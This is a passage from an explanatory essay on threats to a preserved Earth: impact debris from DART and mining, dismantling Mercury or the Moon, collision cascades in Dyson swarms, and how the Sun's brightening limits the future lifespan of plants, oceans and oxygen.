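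Debris from DART poses much less risk to Earth, mainly because Didymos never comes inside Earth's orbit. In *Delivery of DART Impact Ejecta to Mars and Earth*, Peña-Asensio, Küppers and colleagues (2024) simulated the paths of three million particles, launched at up to 1 km/s, over a century. None came within about 1.5 million km of Earth, the region where its gravity dominates the Sun's. In a second simulation, with launch speeds of 1 to 2 km/s, about 0.25% did. All of these were launched at more than 1.5 km/s, and the earliest arrived after seven years. Only about one particle in a million would hit Earth. Cameras at the impact recorded debris moving at up to about 500 m/s, although telescopes measured an average of 1.6 km/s for the finest dust.

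The collision also threw off boulders. The Hubble telescope spotted 37 of them, each 4 to 7 metres wide, and Fenucci and Carbognani (2024) modelled a similar swarm in *Long-term orbital evolution of Dimorphos boulders*. The boulders' orbits come closest to Earth's in about 2,500 years, when they will still be at least 0.02 AU (3 million km) away. Some boulders may eventually hit Mars. Neighbours could therefore limit the danger by mining bodies whose orbits stay clear of Earth's and by releasing waste slowly. Fladeland and colleagues suggest placing some asteroids off limits and issuing licences that require a risk assessment. Simulations that cover a century or a few thousand years cannot show where the debris will be after ten million years.

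Dismantling a planet or moon would put far more material at risk of escaping. Gladman and Coffey (2009) studied natural impacts on Mercury and found that several percent of the fast debris reaches Earth within 30 million years. If miners lost a millionth of Mercury's mass at similar speeds, Earth would receive very roughly ten times as much material as it now does from meteoric dust. Dismantling the Moon would be more dangerous because it is so close. A millionth of its mass is 7 × 10¹⁶ kg, about fifty times the mass of a 10-km asteroid. If that much fell to Earth as dust over a century, it would heat the atmosphere by nearly 3 W/m², about as much as the greenhouse gases that people have added. If it all fell in a single year, it would release more heat than Earth absorbs from the Sun in that year. Nobody appears to have simulated what share of the debris from a dismantled Moon would reach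 Earth.

### Removing Mercury

Planets pull on one another, and over billions of years this could make their orbits cross. The motion is chaotic, so astronomers cannot predict it beyond a few tens of millions of years and can only estimate the odds. *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth* (Laskar and Gastineau, 2009) reports about 2,500 simulations of the next five billion years, with starting positions that differed by less than a metre. Mercury's orbit became very elongated in about 1% of them.

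Most of these cases would leave Earth unharmed. According to IMCCE's *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), a summary from Laskar's institute in Paris, Mercury hit Venus or the Sun in several of them while Earth's orbit barely changed. In one run the disturbance spread to all the inner planets, and Mars passed within 800 km of Earth after 3.34 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau then ran 201 variations on that case. Earth collided with another planet in 48 of them: 29 with Mars, 18 with Venus and one with Mercury.

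The often-quoted 1% is therefore the chance that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable, and the danger to Earth is much smaller. One threatening run in 2,500 suggests a risk of 0.04%, but with only one case the true figure could be from about 0.001% to 0.2%. Kaib and Raymond (2025) added the effect of passing stars and found a chance of about 0.2%, the upper end of that range, that Earth would collide with another planet or leave the solar system.

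Later work has mostly confirmed the odds for Mercury. Mogavero and Laskar (2021), in *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets*, ran 10,560 simulations with a simpler model and got compatible results. *Long-term instability of the inner Solar System* (2022) compared several models and found that all but the crudest agreed with the 1% figure to within a factor of two. It also put the chance that Mercury's orbit becomes highly elongated at only 0.025% in the next two billion years and 0.2% in the next three billion. Plants will last up to about 1.8 billion years without help, so this risk matters mainly for a reserve that somebody keeps habitable for longer.

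Removing Mercury would probably lower the risk. The ellipse of each planet's orbit slowly turns, and *A simple model of the chaotic eccentricity of Mercury* (Boué, Laskar and Farago, 2012) showed that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable when its ellipse turns at nearly the same rate as Jupiter's. Jupiter's pulls then add up instead of averaging out, and they stretch Mercury's orbit. Removing Mercury would eliminate this source of instability, but some chaos would remain because the orbit of Mars also varies strongly over billions of years (Lithwick and Wu, 2010, *Theory of Secular Chaos and Mercury's Orbit*). No published simulation seems to have followed the inner planets for billions of years without Mercury, so the size of the reduction in risk is unknown.

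Dismantling Mercury would have a tiny immediate effect on Earth. If the neighbours spread Mercury's material evenly around the Sun inside Earth's orbit, it would pull on Earth almost exactly as if it were part of the Sun. If they moved all of it beyond Earth's orbit, Earth would drift outward by about 25 km, which would not noticeably change the sunlight it receives.

The neighbours could also keep Mercury and steady its orbit. Harry suggests ejecting mining waste from Mercury at chosen points in its orbit, so that the recoil corrects its path. He calculates that ejecting 0.06% of Mercury's mass at 100 km/s would change its speed by the required 100 m/s. By conservation of momentum it would take about 0.1%, which is still a small part of any serious mining operation. Careless mining is unlikely to make the orbit much less stable unless it pushes Mercury steadily in one direction, because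 tiny random changes alter the planet's unpredictable future but leave the odds of instability much the same.

Dismantling Venus or Mars would be a bigger change. Venus and Jupiter together drive a 405,000-year cycle in the shape of Earth's orbit, which affects the climate. Removing Venus would end that cycle, and the long-term effects on Earth would need separate simulations.

### Losing the Moon

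Tides would change first if the neighbours dismantled the Moon. The Sun raises tides a little less than half as high as the Moon's, so the remaining tides would be about a third the height of today's spring tides, the largest of each fortnight. They would peak at the same times every day. Shore life that depends on a wide strip between high and low tide would lose most of it. *Habitable Zones in the Universe* also credits tides with mixing minerals from the continents into the sea. Munk and Wunsch estimated in 1998 that tides supply about half of the energy that mixes the deep ocean, so currents would probably weaken. Nobody appears to have modelled the combined effect on today's oceans and the life in them.

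The Moon also steadies the tilt of Earth's axis, which varies only between 22.1 and 24.5 degrees over 41,000 years. The Moon and the Sun pull on Earth's equatorial bulge, which makes the axis trace a circle once every 26,000 years. Without the Moon, each circle would take about 80,000 years. The other planets rock the plane of Earth's orbit over periods of roughly 50,000 to 230,000 years, and because the axis's period would then fall within that range, these small pushes could build up.

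Estimates of how far a moonless Earth's axis would tip vary. Laskar and colleagues calculated in 1993 that the tilt could range from 0 to about 85 degrees. Lissauer, Barnes and Chambers (2012) simulated a moonless Earth directly for up to two billion years and found much smaller changes. Li and Batygin (2014), in *On the Spin-axis Dynamics of a Moonless Earth*, stress that the speed of the changes matters as well as their possible range. *Pre-LHB Evolution of the Earth's Obliquity* (2014) gives a range of 0 to 45 degrees over billions of years, and a simulation in *GRIT* (2021), which treats Earth as a rigid, slightly flattened body, shows large swings below about 40 degrees. These results are compatible, since the 1993 range describes where the axis could eventually go, while the later work describes how far it gets in the time available, which is more useful for a reserve.

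At a tilt below 45 degrees, the equator would still be warmer than the poles on average. The poles receive more sunlight over the year than the equator only at tilts above 57 degrees, according to *How common are Earth-Moon planetary systems?* (2011), or above 54 degrees by the usual calculation. But seasons would be much harsher than today's at a tilt of 40 degrees, and would almost vanish near zero. Benn notes in *The moon and the origin of life* that changes of about one degree may have triggered recent ice ages. Losing the Moon would probably leave Earth habitable but would disrupt its present climate and ecosystems.

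The neighbours could take much of the Moon without causing any of this. A thin swarm at Mercury's distance contains 3 × 10²⁰ kg, or 0.4% of the Moon's mass, and removing that much would lower the lunar tides by the same 0.4%. By a rough estimate, they could remove more than half of the Moon before the precession of Earth's axis slowed enough for the axis to respond strongly to the other planets. Well before then, falling debris would be a greater danger to Earth than the missing mass.

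## Collisions between collectors and the dust they leave

Finished collectors can hit one another for as long as they orbit, whereas mining debris stops accumulating when the mining stops. In *Ground to Dust* (2025), Brian Lacki, an astronomer who searches for extraterrestrial technology, concluded that most swarms would grind themselves to dust within a few million years of losing their guidance, and that a disordered one could do so in days.

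### Why the orbits cross

The Sun shines in all directions, so a swarm that catches most of its light needs collectors over the Sun's poles as well as its equator. Two circular orbits of the same size but different tilt always cross at two points, like great circles on a globe. Collectors on such orbits must pass the crossings at different times, so they have to steer. A collector moving one millimetre per second too fast is nearly 100 km out of place after a year, according to the formula for nudged asteroids.

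Builders could instead give each ring of collectors its own distance from the Sun, so that no two rings touch. But each ring then needs its own shell of space, and Lacki shows that only a limited number fit. A swarm with more rings than that has to let them cross and rely on timing to avoid collisions.

### How fast a disordered swarm destroys itself

Suppose that guidance fails and the orbits become random. A ray of sunlight crossing the swarm has a chance F of hitting a collector, where F is the covering fraction. A collector that travels the same distance through the swarm runs about the same risk. If the swarm is as thick as its distance from the Sun, a collector covers that distance in P/2π, where P is its orbital period, so the average time before another collector hits it is

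t ≈ P / (2πF)

Lacki often rounds this to one orbital period divided by the covering fraction, which at 1 AU gives one year for a full swarm, a century for 1% coverage and 10,000 years for 0.01%. The table uses the fuller formula. It also shows the cascade time, which is how long fragments take to destroy most of the original collectors. Lacki published the figures for a full swarm at 1 AU, and the others follow from his equations.

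| Covering fraction | Average time to a hit, 1 AU | Cascade time, 1 AU | Average time to a hit, Mercury's distance | Cascade time, Mercury's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.16 years | 0.006 years (2.3 days) | 14 days | 6 hours |
| 1% | 16 years | 8 months | 4 years | 26 days |
| 0.01% | 1,600 years | 63 years | 390 years | 7 years |

The time to a collision is an average for each collector. In a swarm of a billion collectors, the first collision would come within a minute, even at 0.01% coverage.

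The cascade takes less time than the average time to a hit because each crash multiplies the number of projectiles. Lacki assumes that shattering a kilogram of collector takes 100,000 joules, two and a half times the usual figure for satellites. At 30 km/s, the orbital speed at 1 AU, a kilogram has 450 million joules of kinetic energy, so a fragment can shatter a collector 4,400 times its own mass. Most pieces from the first crashes are too small to shatter a collector, but each one digs out about 440 times its own mass on impact, and some of the ejected pieces are large enough to shatter one. Doubling the collision speed shortens the cascade about sixfold.

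Stronger materials would slow the cascade but not prevent it. Lacki estimates that the strongest chemically possible material would break in collisions at about 11 km/s, well below orbital speed at 1 AU. His model is accurate only to an order of magnitude because it assumes that every collision has the same speed and every object the same strength. Even if the result were off by a factor of ten, a disordered full swarm would still have very little time.

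Low Earth orbit has a much milder version of the problem. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned in 1978 that collisions between satellites could set off a chain reaction, now called the Kessler syndrome. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) estimates that there are more than a million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 cm, with crossing speeds of about 10 km/s. A ten-year forecast in *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026), for the case without a detonation, gives about 12 collisions and 2,650 new fragments of at least 10 cm. The cascade is slow because satellites cover only about a billionth of the sphere around Earth and because the thin upper air gradually removes low debris, whereas there is no air to remove debris around the Sun.

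### How long an orderly swarm could last

Builders who planned for neglect could make a swarm last much longer. Lacki's most durable design has circular rings of collectors at different distances from the Sun, with the tilt changing only slightly from one ring to the next. When neighbouring rings spread and touch, their collectors are moving almost in parallel and bump too gently to break. But the bumps pass momentum from ring to ring until collectors on very different orbits meet at high speed. Lacki thinks this could destroy the swarm within perhaps tens of collision times. Wide gaps between groups of rings would delay the destruction, as would hooks that made colliding collectors stick together.

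Jupiter would be the main cause of the rings overlapping. If a collector's orbit is tilted more than about 39° from Jupiter's, the planet's pull slowly stretches the orbit into a long ellipse while reducing its tilt, then reverses both changes. One cycle of this Lidov–Kozai effect takes about 150,000 years at 1 AU and, by Lacki's formula, about 600,000 at Mercury's distance. Collisions become destructive long before the cycle ends, because at 1 AU an orbit only has to stray about 1% closer to the Sun and 1% farther out for that to happen.

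Sunlight disturbs the rings too. The warm side of a rotating panel radiates more heat than the cool side, which pushes the panel along or against its orbit. This could disturb rings of thin metal panels in as little as 1.5 million years at 1 AU, or 90,000 years at Mercury's distance. Panels with different spins and surfaces drift differently, so even those that start on the same orbit spread apart.

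Orbits between about 0.04 and 0.2 AU are safer because an effect of general relativity turns each orbit's ellipse fast enough to suppress the Lidov–Kozai cycle. A swarm at 10 solar radii, which Harry favours to save material, would be just within this zone. But sunlight disturbs thin panels most strongly there, and if collisions started, a disordered full swarm would last only minutes according to Lacki's equations.

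Collectors that float on sunlight could avoid the crossings. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, found that a dense cloud of floating reflectors could stay in place without steering, because each reflector shades those behind it. A reflector that drifts outward gets less light and sinks back, and one that drifts inward gets more and rises. As the Sun brightened, the cloud would expand instead of blowing away. Comets could still hit it. The calculation also assumes a uniform cloud all the way around the Sun, so nobody has shown that it would stay stable with a gap for Earth.

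*Dust to Dust* (Lacki 2026) calls this an elegant solution but notes that worn mirrors or failed pointing might upset the balance. It otherwise keeps the 2025 result, gives the collision time in its simpler form, and emphasises that the finest grains escape the cascade because sunlight blows them out of the solar system.

### The dust veil

Grinding up a swarm makes it cast a larger shadow. In a solid collector, most of the material lies in the shade of its own surface, and breaking it up exposes that material to the light. Lacki's formula for the greatest possible opacity is

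τ = 3Fs / (4a)

where s is the thickness of the collectors, a is the radius of the grains, and the share of light that passes straight through is e^(−τ). Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weigh as much as iron half a millimetre thick. If a swarm of them covering 1% of the sphere became grains one micrometre in radius, τ would be about 3.8 and only 2% of the sunlight would pass straight through. At 0.01% coverage, the dust would block about 4%. Dust would also drift into any gap that the neighbours had left for Earth. Collectors made of film a micrometre thick would cast hardly any more shadow as dust than they did whole.

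Lacki expects the veil to be brief. Sunlight pushes rocky grains smaller than about 0.4 micrometres in radius out of the solar system in about one orbit, and collisions keep breaking larger grains into smaller ones. Dense clouds would clear more slowly, though, because the inner grains shade the outer ones. Ghosh, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *The fate of Mercury's ejected mantle*, studied a natural case, a giant impact that strips rock from Mercury. If the rock vaporises and condenses into millimetre- to centimetre-sized droplets, the cloud becomes too opaque for sunlight to clear efficiently. The grains wear down to nanometres, settle into a thin disc and escape only from its surfaces. The simulated clouds have masses of 0.02 to 0.5 Earth masses. A full swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is reasonably comparable, since it would have about 0.03 Earth masses and its thin panels would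 expose about as much surface per kilogram as millimetre droplets.

The momentum of sunlight gives a rough limit on how fast the dust could leave. This estimate, and those below for the amount reaching Earth, are inferences and not published results. Sunlight carries momentum L/c each second, where L is the Sun's output and c is the speed of light. A kilogram of dust orbiting at speed v must absorb about πv/2 of momentum to escape. At Mercury's distance, the most that sunlight could remove is therefore

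(L/c) / (πv/2) ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ kg per year

At that rate a full swarm would take about 300 years to clear and a 1% swarm about three. A 0.01% swarm is light enough to clear in about one orbit, as Lacki expects.

Earth's surface could stay above freezing on average behind the veil if the dust surrounded the Sun on all sides, because the dust would return the energy it absorbs as infrared, as collectors do. A disc of dust close to Earth's orbital plane would cool the planet more, because it would block light on its way to Earth but radiate much of the heat in other directions. In either case, plants would lose most of their light. Scattered light would keep the days from being completely dark, but three years behind a dense veil would ruin harvests around the world.

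### What reaches Earth

If dust left evenly in all directions, Earth would catch a somewhat larger share of it than the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ it catches of sunlight, because it also sweeps up grains as it moves. At the maximum rate of clearing, 200 to 500 million tonnes a year would enter the atmosphere, about ten thousand times the present infall of space dust. If such fine grains stayed aloft for a year, they would form a haze several times thicker than the one from Pinatubo's 1991 eruption, which cooled the world by about half a degree. For a 0.01% swarm, the total would be only about 10 million tonnes.

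Satellites would fare worse than people on the ground. Grains would strike them at about 40 km/s, and by Lacki's cratering rule the maximum flow would erode exposed aluminium by roughly a millimetre a year. Solar panels would probably fail within months, and the reserve would lose the spacecraft it needed to watch for asteroids or shade the planet.

Earth may have had a comparable infall of dust before. About 466 million years ago, an asteroid some 150 km across broke up in the asteroid belt. Schmitz, Farley and colleagues (2019), in *An extraterrestrial trigger for the mid-Ordovician ice age*, traced the dust in limestone from Sweden and Russia. Grains of chromite, a mineral that survives the fall through the atmosphere, became 100 to 1,000 times more common and stayed abundant for over two million years. Helium-3, which marks the finest dust, rose at the same level. Much of the helium has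 since leaked out, so Schmitz and colleagues used younger deposits to estimate that fine dust increased 1,000 to 10,000 times. Sea level began to fall when the same layer formed, and they argue that the dust cooled Earth and caused or strengthened an ice age.

Rasmussen, Thibault and Rasmussen dispute the timing in *Middle Ordovician astrochronology decouples asteroid breakup from glacially-induced biotic radiations* (2021). They counted climate cycles in Norwegian limestone and found that the cooling began 800,000 years before the meteorites arrived. Whichever dating is right, marine life survived the dust, so a similar amount would be unlikely to sterilise Earth. We can learn little from the rocks about how it would affect farming or modern ecosystems on land.

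Larger fragments would stay in orbit longer. Ghosh and colleagues simulated ten million years of motion for 40,000 particles released near Mercury, ignoring collisions between the particles. Of these, 17,387 hit Mercury, 3,279 hit Venus and only 44 hit Earth. Pieces of thin collector would burn up in the atmosphere, so the main danger would again be to satellites.

A failed swarm outside Earth's orbit could be worse. Sunlight acts as a drag on grains too large for it to blow away, so they slowly spiral towards the Sun. Grains from an outer swarm would cross Earth's orbit on the way, while those from an inner swarm would move away from Earth. According to Schmitz and colleagues, micrometre-sized grains from the inner asteroid belt take about 10,000 years to reach Earth, and grains larger than a tenth of a millimetre normally take 0.3 to 2 million years. Peters's partial sphere at 2.13 AU would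 weigh about 20,000 times as much as the asteroid that broke up. Collisions would turn much of it into grains fine enough to blow away, but nobody appears to have calculated how much would drift inward.

### Dependence on upkeep

Even a working swarm would shed some dust. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, expect maintenance and eventual disassembly, as well as collisions, to produce debris. If a full swarm at Mercury's distance lost a few ten-millionths of its mass each year as fine dust, it would double the amount of dust that naturally falls on Earth.

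Preventing a cascade would take little energy. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) lists steering and debris control as requirements for any swarm, and Lacki calculates that sunlight could power the steering. At 1 AU, reflected light could change the speed of a collector weighing a tonne per square metre by 0.14 km/s every thousand years. Correcting an orbit that is 1% out of round takes a change of about 0.3 km/s, and the planets would take tens of thousands of years to distort an orbit that much. The difficulty is keeping the equipment working for that long. Lacki suggests robots that repair and replace themselves.

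He also considers a permanent alternative, removing the planets that disturb the swarm. Earth is one of them, and he estimates that taking it apart would use only a few days of the Sun's energy output. Neighbours who valued Earth would have to accept a swarm that needed constant attention.

The reserve would depend on its neighbours to maintain the swarm, and could not do so from Earth. Neighbours who had always treated Earth well might die out, lose interest or leave for another star. The swarm they abandoned could start to break up within months if its rings crossed, or after hundreds of thousands of years if the rings were well spaced. A promise not to harm Earth would therefore have to include dismantling the swarm before abandoning it, and even that would not help if the neighbours died out suddenly.

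## What the brightening Sun does to an Earth left alone

Even if the neighbours kept their swarm in perfect repair, or never built one, Earth would eventually become uninhabitable, because the Sun grows brighter as it ages. Schröder and Smith (2008), in *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, put the present rate at 1% every 110 million years. With no change in the atmosphere, this would warm Earth about a million times more slowly than people are warming it now. Astronomers often say that life on Earth has about a billion years left. Recent work suggests that the last plants could survive for nearly twice that long, but people might be in serious trouble in less than half the time.

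### Why the Sun brightens

The Sun shines by fusing hydrogen into helium in its core. Each fusion turns four hydrogen nuclei into one helium nucleus, which leaves fewer particles to exert pressure at a given temperature. The weight of the layers above then squeezes the core until it is denser and hotter, and hotter hydrogen fuses faster. The Sun therefore gives off more energy as it uses up its fuel. The astrophysicist Douglas Gough, quoted in Feulner's *The Faint Young Sun Problem* (2012), called the brightening "an inevitable consequence of Newtonian physics" and of the way fusion depends on density, temperature and composition.

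Solar models agree closely on the rate. Physicists once had a reason to doubt the models, because detectors on Earth picked up fewer neutrinos from the Sun than expected, but the error turned out to lie in the theory of neutrinos. Haqq-Misra and Wolf use a simple formula for future sunlight, which Ken Caldeira and James Kasting published in 1992:

S/S₀ = (1 − 0.38 × t/4.55)⁻¹

Here S₀ is today's insolation and t is the time from now in billions of years. For t = 1 the bracket is 1 − 0.0835, and its inverse is 1.091, so the Sun will be about 9% brighter. The last column below allows for Earth's albedo and averages over the globe.

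| Time from now | S/S₀ | Insolation (W/m²) | Extra sunlight absorbed (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion years | 1.008 | 1,372 | 2 |
| 0.5 billion years | 1.044 | 1,420 | 10 |
| 1 billion years | 1.091 | 1,485 | 22 |
| 2 billion years | 1.201 | 1,634 | 48 |

A billion years of brightening adds as much heat as five to six doublings of carbon dioxide. In Harry's own simulation, the Sun takes 1.7 billion years to brighten by 10%, but in standard models it takes about 1.1 billion at most.

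The same formula, run backwards, makes the newborn Sun 28% fainter than today's. Feulner notes that under the present atmosphere Earth would have been frozen for its first two billion years, yet ancient rocks show liquid water throughout much of that time. More greenhouse gas most likely kept the planet warm, though he regards the problem as unsolved. Wolf, Shields and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Habitable Zones* that a planet of a Sun-like star can stay habitable for at most 2.4 billion years if nothing regulates its carbon dioxide. Earth has stayed habitable for much longer, which is good evidence that some kind of thermostat works. But it would have to reduce greenhouse gas to offset a brighter Sun, and carbon dioxide is already only about 0.04% of the air.

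### Overheating and starvation

The most likely thermostat is silicate weathering. Rain reacts with rock, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where shell-building animals turn them into limestone. Some of the limestone sinks into the mantle at the edges of tectonic plates, where heat releases the carbon, and volcanoes return it to the air. In the long run, weathering has to remove as much carbon dioxide as volcanoes supply. A brighter Sun speeds up weathering, so carbon dioxide falls until removal and supply balance again.

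The brightening Sun could kill plants through heat or through a lack of carbon dioxide. If weathering responds weakly to warmth, carbon dioxide stays high and plants overheat. A strong response would keep Earth cool, but carbon dioxide would fall too low for plants to survive.

Trees, wheat, rice and most other plants use C3 photosynthesis, which accounts for 70 to 82% of plant growth on land. C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves and can live on much less of it. Today's air has more than 420 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. Most studies have assumed that C3 plants need at least 150 ppm and C4 plants at least 10 ppm, and that neither can survive above 50 °C.

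How strongly weathering responds is the main dispute. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, use the standard expression for its rate:

W/W₀ = exp((T − T₀)/Tₑ) × (p/p₀)^β

W is the weathering rate, T the temperature and p the amount of carbon dioxide in the soil, with the subscript 0 marking their values before industry. Tₑ is the warming in degrees that multiplies the rate by 2.7, so a small Tₑ means a strong response. The exponent β measures how much the rate depends on carbon dioxide. If volcanoes keep erupting at their present rate, W has to return to W₀, and then

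p/p₀ = exp(−(T − T₀) / (βTₑ))

With Caldeira and Kasting's values (Tₑ = 13.7 and β = 0.25), soil carbon dioxide would fall by 77% with 5 degrees of warming. It would fall by only about a third with the values that other researchers fitted to Earth's past climate in 2017 (Tₑ = 31 and β = 0.41). Whether plants die from a lack of carbon dioxide or from heat can therefore depend on small differences in how rock dissolves.

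### From 100 million years to 1.8 billion

In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plants had only about 100 million years left. They expected carbon dioxide to fall to 150 ppm by then, which would kill C3 plants, and they treated that loss as the end of the biosphere. Caldeira and Kasting pointed out in 1992 that C4 plants could survive down to 10 ppm, a level their model reached after 0.9 billion years. They estimated that Earth would overheat in 1.5 billion years and lose its oceans about a billion years after that.

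Most studies over the next three decades gave figures between 0.5 and 1.3 billion years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Haqq-Misra and Wolf point out that many of the studies reused Caldeira and Kasting's climate model or a closely related one, and Graham and colleagues note that nearly all assumed the same limits for plants.

Graham and colleagues changed the assumptions about both weathering and plants. In their model, C4 photosynthesis works down to 2.9 ppm of carbon dioxide, and they raised the plants' heat limit to 65 °C. With Caldeira and Kasting's weathering, the plants starve for lack of carbon dioxide after 1.3 billion years. With the newer weathering values, carbon dioxide falls for about 1.1 billion years and then starts to rise again, because dying plants put less of it into the soil, which slows weathering. The plants then die from overheating after 1.8 billion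 years. Over the full range of plausible weathering values, plants survive for between 0.55 and 1.86 billion years.

The heat limit of 65 °C is generous. It comes from a grass that grows near hot springs and can stay healthy for weeks with its roots at 65 °C for ten hours a day, but only with the help of a fungus that carries a particular virus. A plant that tolerates 65 °C for part of the day might not survive on a planet where that is the average. The poles would be cooler than the average, but the model has no geography, so it cannot show how much refuge they would offer. With the older limit of 50 °C, plants die out a few hundred million years earlier.

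In both of these simulations C3 plants die out far earlier, after 0.5 billion years with the old weathering values and 0.8 billion with the new. This result is less prominent but matters more to a reserve, because most present-day forests and many staple crops are C3 plants and would be lost. The "complex biosphere" of the following billion years would consist of C4 plants and whatever could live on them.

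Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, added two complications. The first is seafloor weathering, in which seawater reacts with the volcanic rock of the ocean floor. If this reaction is very sensitive to temperature, it could shorten plants' survival by about 300 million years and make them die from lack of carbon dioxide instead of overheating. The second is that volcanic activity varies, and plants already short of carbon dioxide could die out during a long quiet spell. They simulated this 10,000 times at each of several levels of variation, with strong seafloor weathering. Fewer than 1% of the simulated Earths lost their plants within 800 million years at a low level of variation, compared with 84% at the highest level.

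They conclude that early extinction is unlikely, but the intermediate level, which they say best matches reconstructions of past volcanism, also produced a sizeable share of early extinctions. These results probably exaggerate the danger, because at such levels their random process often takes volcanic output almost to zero.

### A three-dimensional model of the next two billion years

Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model instead of the simple ones. They ran it 29 times, for six dates from the present to two billion years ahead and for carbon dioxide levels from 400 ppm down to zero. Each run gives the climate Earth would settle into under fixed conditions. The model does not calculate weathering, so they used the runs to trace two extreme cases. With weak weathering, carbon dioxide stays at 400 ppm and Earth warms. With strong weathering, carbon dioxide falls enough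 to keep Earth at its present temperature.

| Time from now | Average temperature at 400 ppm | Carbon dioxide that keeps Earth near 15 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 15 °C | 400 ppm |
| 0.5 billion years | 23 °C | 135 ppm |
| 1 billion years | 28 °C | 34 ppm |
| 1.5 billion years | 36 °C | 6 ppm |
| 2 billion years | 75 °C | 0.45 ppm |

A billion years from now, Earth could be 13 degrees warmer than today or no warmer, depending on how much carbon dioxide is in the air. In the warm case, the average temperature of the whole planet would be slightly higher than that of the tropics now. In an intermediate case, with 180 ppm of carbon dioxide, Earth would average 25 °C. Even with no carbon dioxide, it would average 7 °C two billion years from now, so losing the gas would not freeze the planet.

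In the weak case, Earth passes 50 °C after 1.68 billion years and 65 °C after 1.87 billion. In the strong case, carbon dioxide falls to 10 ppm after 1.35 billion years and 2.9 ppm after 1.64 billion. Haqq-Misra and Wolf suggest that some plants could last until carbon dioxide reaches 1 ppm, after 1.84 billion years. Cacti, agaves and other plants that use CAM, a third kind of photosynthesis, can reuse the carbon dioxide from their own respiration, and some water plants can take up dissolved bicarbonate instead. Nobody has measured how CAM plants respond to such conditions, so the 1 ppm figure is tentative and the upper end of the strong case is partly a guess.

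The dates are also less precise than they look. All of them match straight-line estimates between the model runs, with carbon dioxide on a logarithmic scale. The weak case has no run between 36 °C at 1.5 billion years and 75 °C at 2 billion, and both heat limits fall in that gap. Using an earlier version of the same model, Wolf and Toon (2015), in *The evolution of habitable climates under the brightening sun*, found that Earth stayed below 37 °C with 10% more sunlight but jumped above 57 °C at 12.5%, which the Sun will reach in about 1.3 billion years. In the 2026 version, Earth is still at 36 °C with 14.3% more sunlight, so any such jump must come later. If there is one, plants could pass both heat limits almost together, at any time between 1.5 and 2 billion years from now.

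Still, this is the best set of estimates so far. The three-dimensional model represents effects that the older ones left out, and extreme assumptions about weathering give similar maximum lifetimes. Haqq-Misra and Wolf do not claim that their model is right, and they recommend that other groups repeat the work with different models. Plants might evolve to tolerate more heat or less carbon dioxide, which none of these models allows for.

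### When plate tectonics stops

The longest estimates assume that volcanoes will keep supplying carbon dioxide, but Earth's interior is cooling. Harry cites an estimate that plate tectonics will end in about 1.45 billion years. The 47 terawatts of heat that drive it are only 0.03% of the sunlight reaching Earth, but the moving plates recycle carbon and other elements and build new mountains for rain to erode.

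The loss might not shorten the life of plants by much. Zhu and colleagues found that a gradual slowing of volcanic activity would shorten it by at most 100 million years. In the simulations of Graham and colleagues that end in overheating, a weaker supply of carbon dioxide can prolong life because it keeps the planet cooler. But plants already short of carbon dioxide would suffer badly. A complete halt in volcanic activity would be worse than a slowdown, but Mars and Venus show that volcanoes do not depend entirely on moving plates.

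### When the oceans go

Very little water escapes from Earth today, because most water vapour freezes out of rising air before it reaches the stratosphere. Harry gives the present loss as 0.3 kg per second. Over a billion years, that would lower the sea by about 2.5 centimetres. (He calculates that the oceans would last 1.4 × 10¹⁵ years at this rate. The correct figure is a tenth of that, which is still far longer than anyone needs.)

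A hotter Earth could lose its oceans in two ways. In a moist greenhouse, the stratosphere becomes damp, ultraviolet light splits the water there, and the hydrogen escapes into space. In a runaway greenhouse, the oceans evaporate completely, as they would under extreme industrial heating.

Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, expect the brightening Sun to cause a runaway greenhouse. Air saturated with water vapour cannot radiate more than about 282 W/m², however hot the ground below it. Simple models that treat the air as saturated everywhere had put the threshold at about 6% more sunlight. In Leconte and colleagues' three-dimensional model, the subtropics radiate extra heat because they stay dry, as the air sinking over them has already dropped its rain. Clouds have the opposite effect, because they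 form higher up as Earth warms and trap more heat than they keep out by reflecting sunlight. On balance, the threshold rises to 10% more sunlight, which Earth will receive in about 1.1 billion years.

Wolf and Toon found no runaway greenhouse even with 21% more sunlight. In their model, the oceans start losing substantial amounts of water to space at 19%, through a moist greenhouse. Haqq-Misra and Wolf report that Wolf and Toon expected Earth to be uninhabitable within about 2.1 billion years. Leconte and colleagues, however, found that the stratosphere stays too dry for this kind of loss.

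The two groups' estimates differ by a billion years, and no observation can show which is right, because nobody has observed clouds on an Earth this hot. They differ much less on when Earth becomes too hot for people. Leconte and colleagues calculate that the oceans boil at 10% more sunlight, while Wolf and Toon calculate an average temperature above 57 °C at 12.5%. The billion-year difference matters more to neighbours who arrive late to rescue Earth, because it determines whether any ocean would be left to save.

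A moist greenhouse would also remove the oceans slowly. Wolf and colleagues estimate that Earth's oceans would take about a billion years to escape at a surface temperature of 82 °C. At 75 °C, the temperature of the hottest 2026 run, they would take around three billion years, and with 180 ppm of carbon dioxide instead of 400 they would probably not escape at all. *The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) argues that an Earth without oxygen would lose water more slowly, because it would have little ozone to warm its upper air and less water would get high enough to escape.

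### When the oxygen goes

People could suffocate before any of this happens. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, simulated how carbon, oxygen, sulphur and phosphorus move between the air, the sea and the rocks. They started about 400,000 simulations 600 million years in the past, each with different assumptions, kept the 4,787 that ended up with roughly today's air, temperature and seawater, and ran those into the future.

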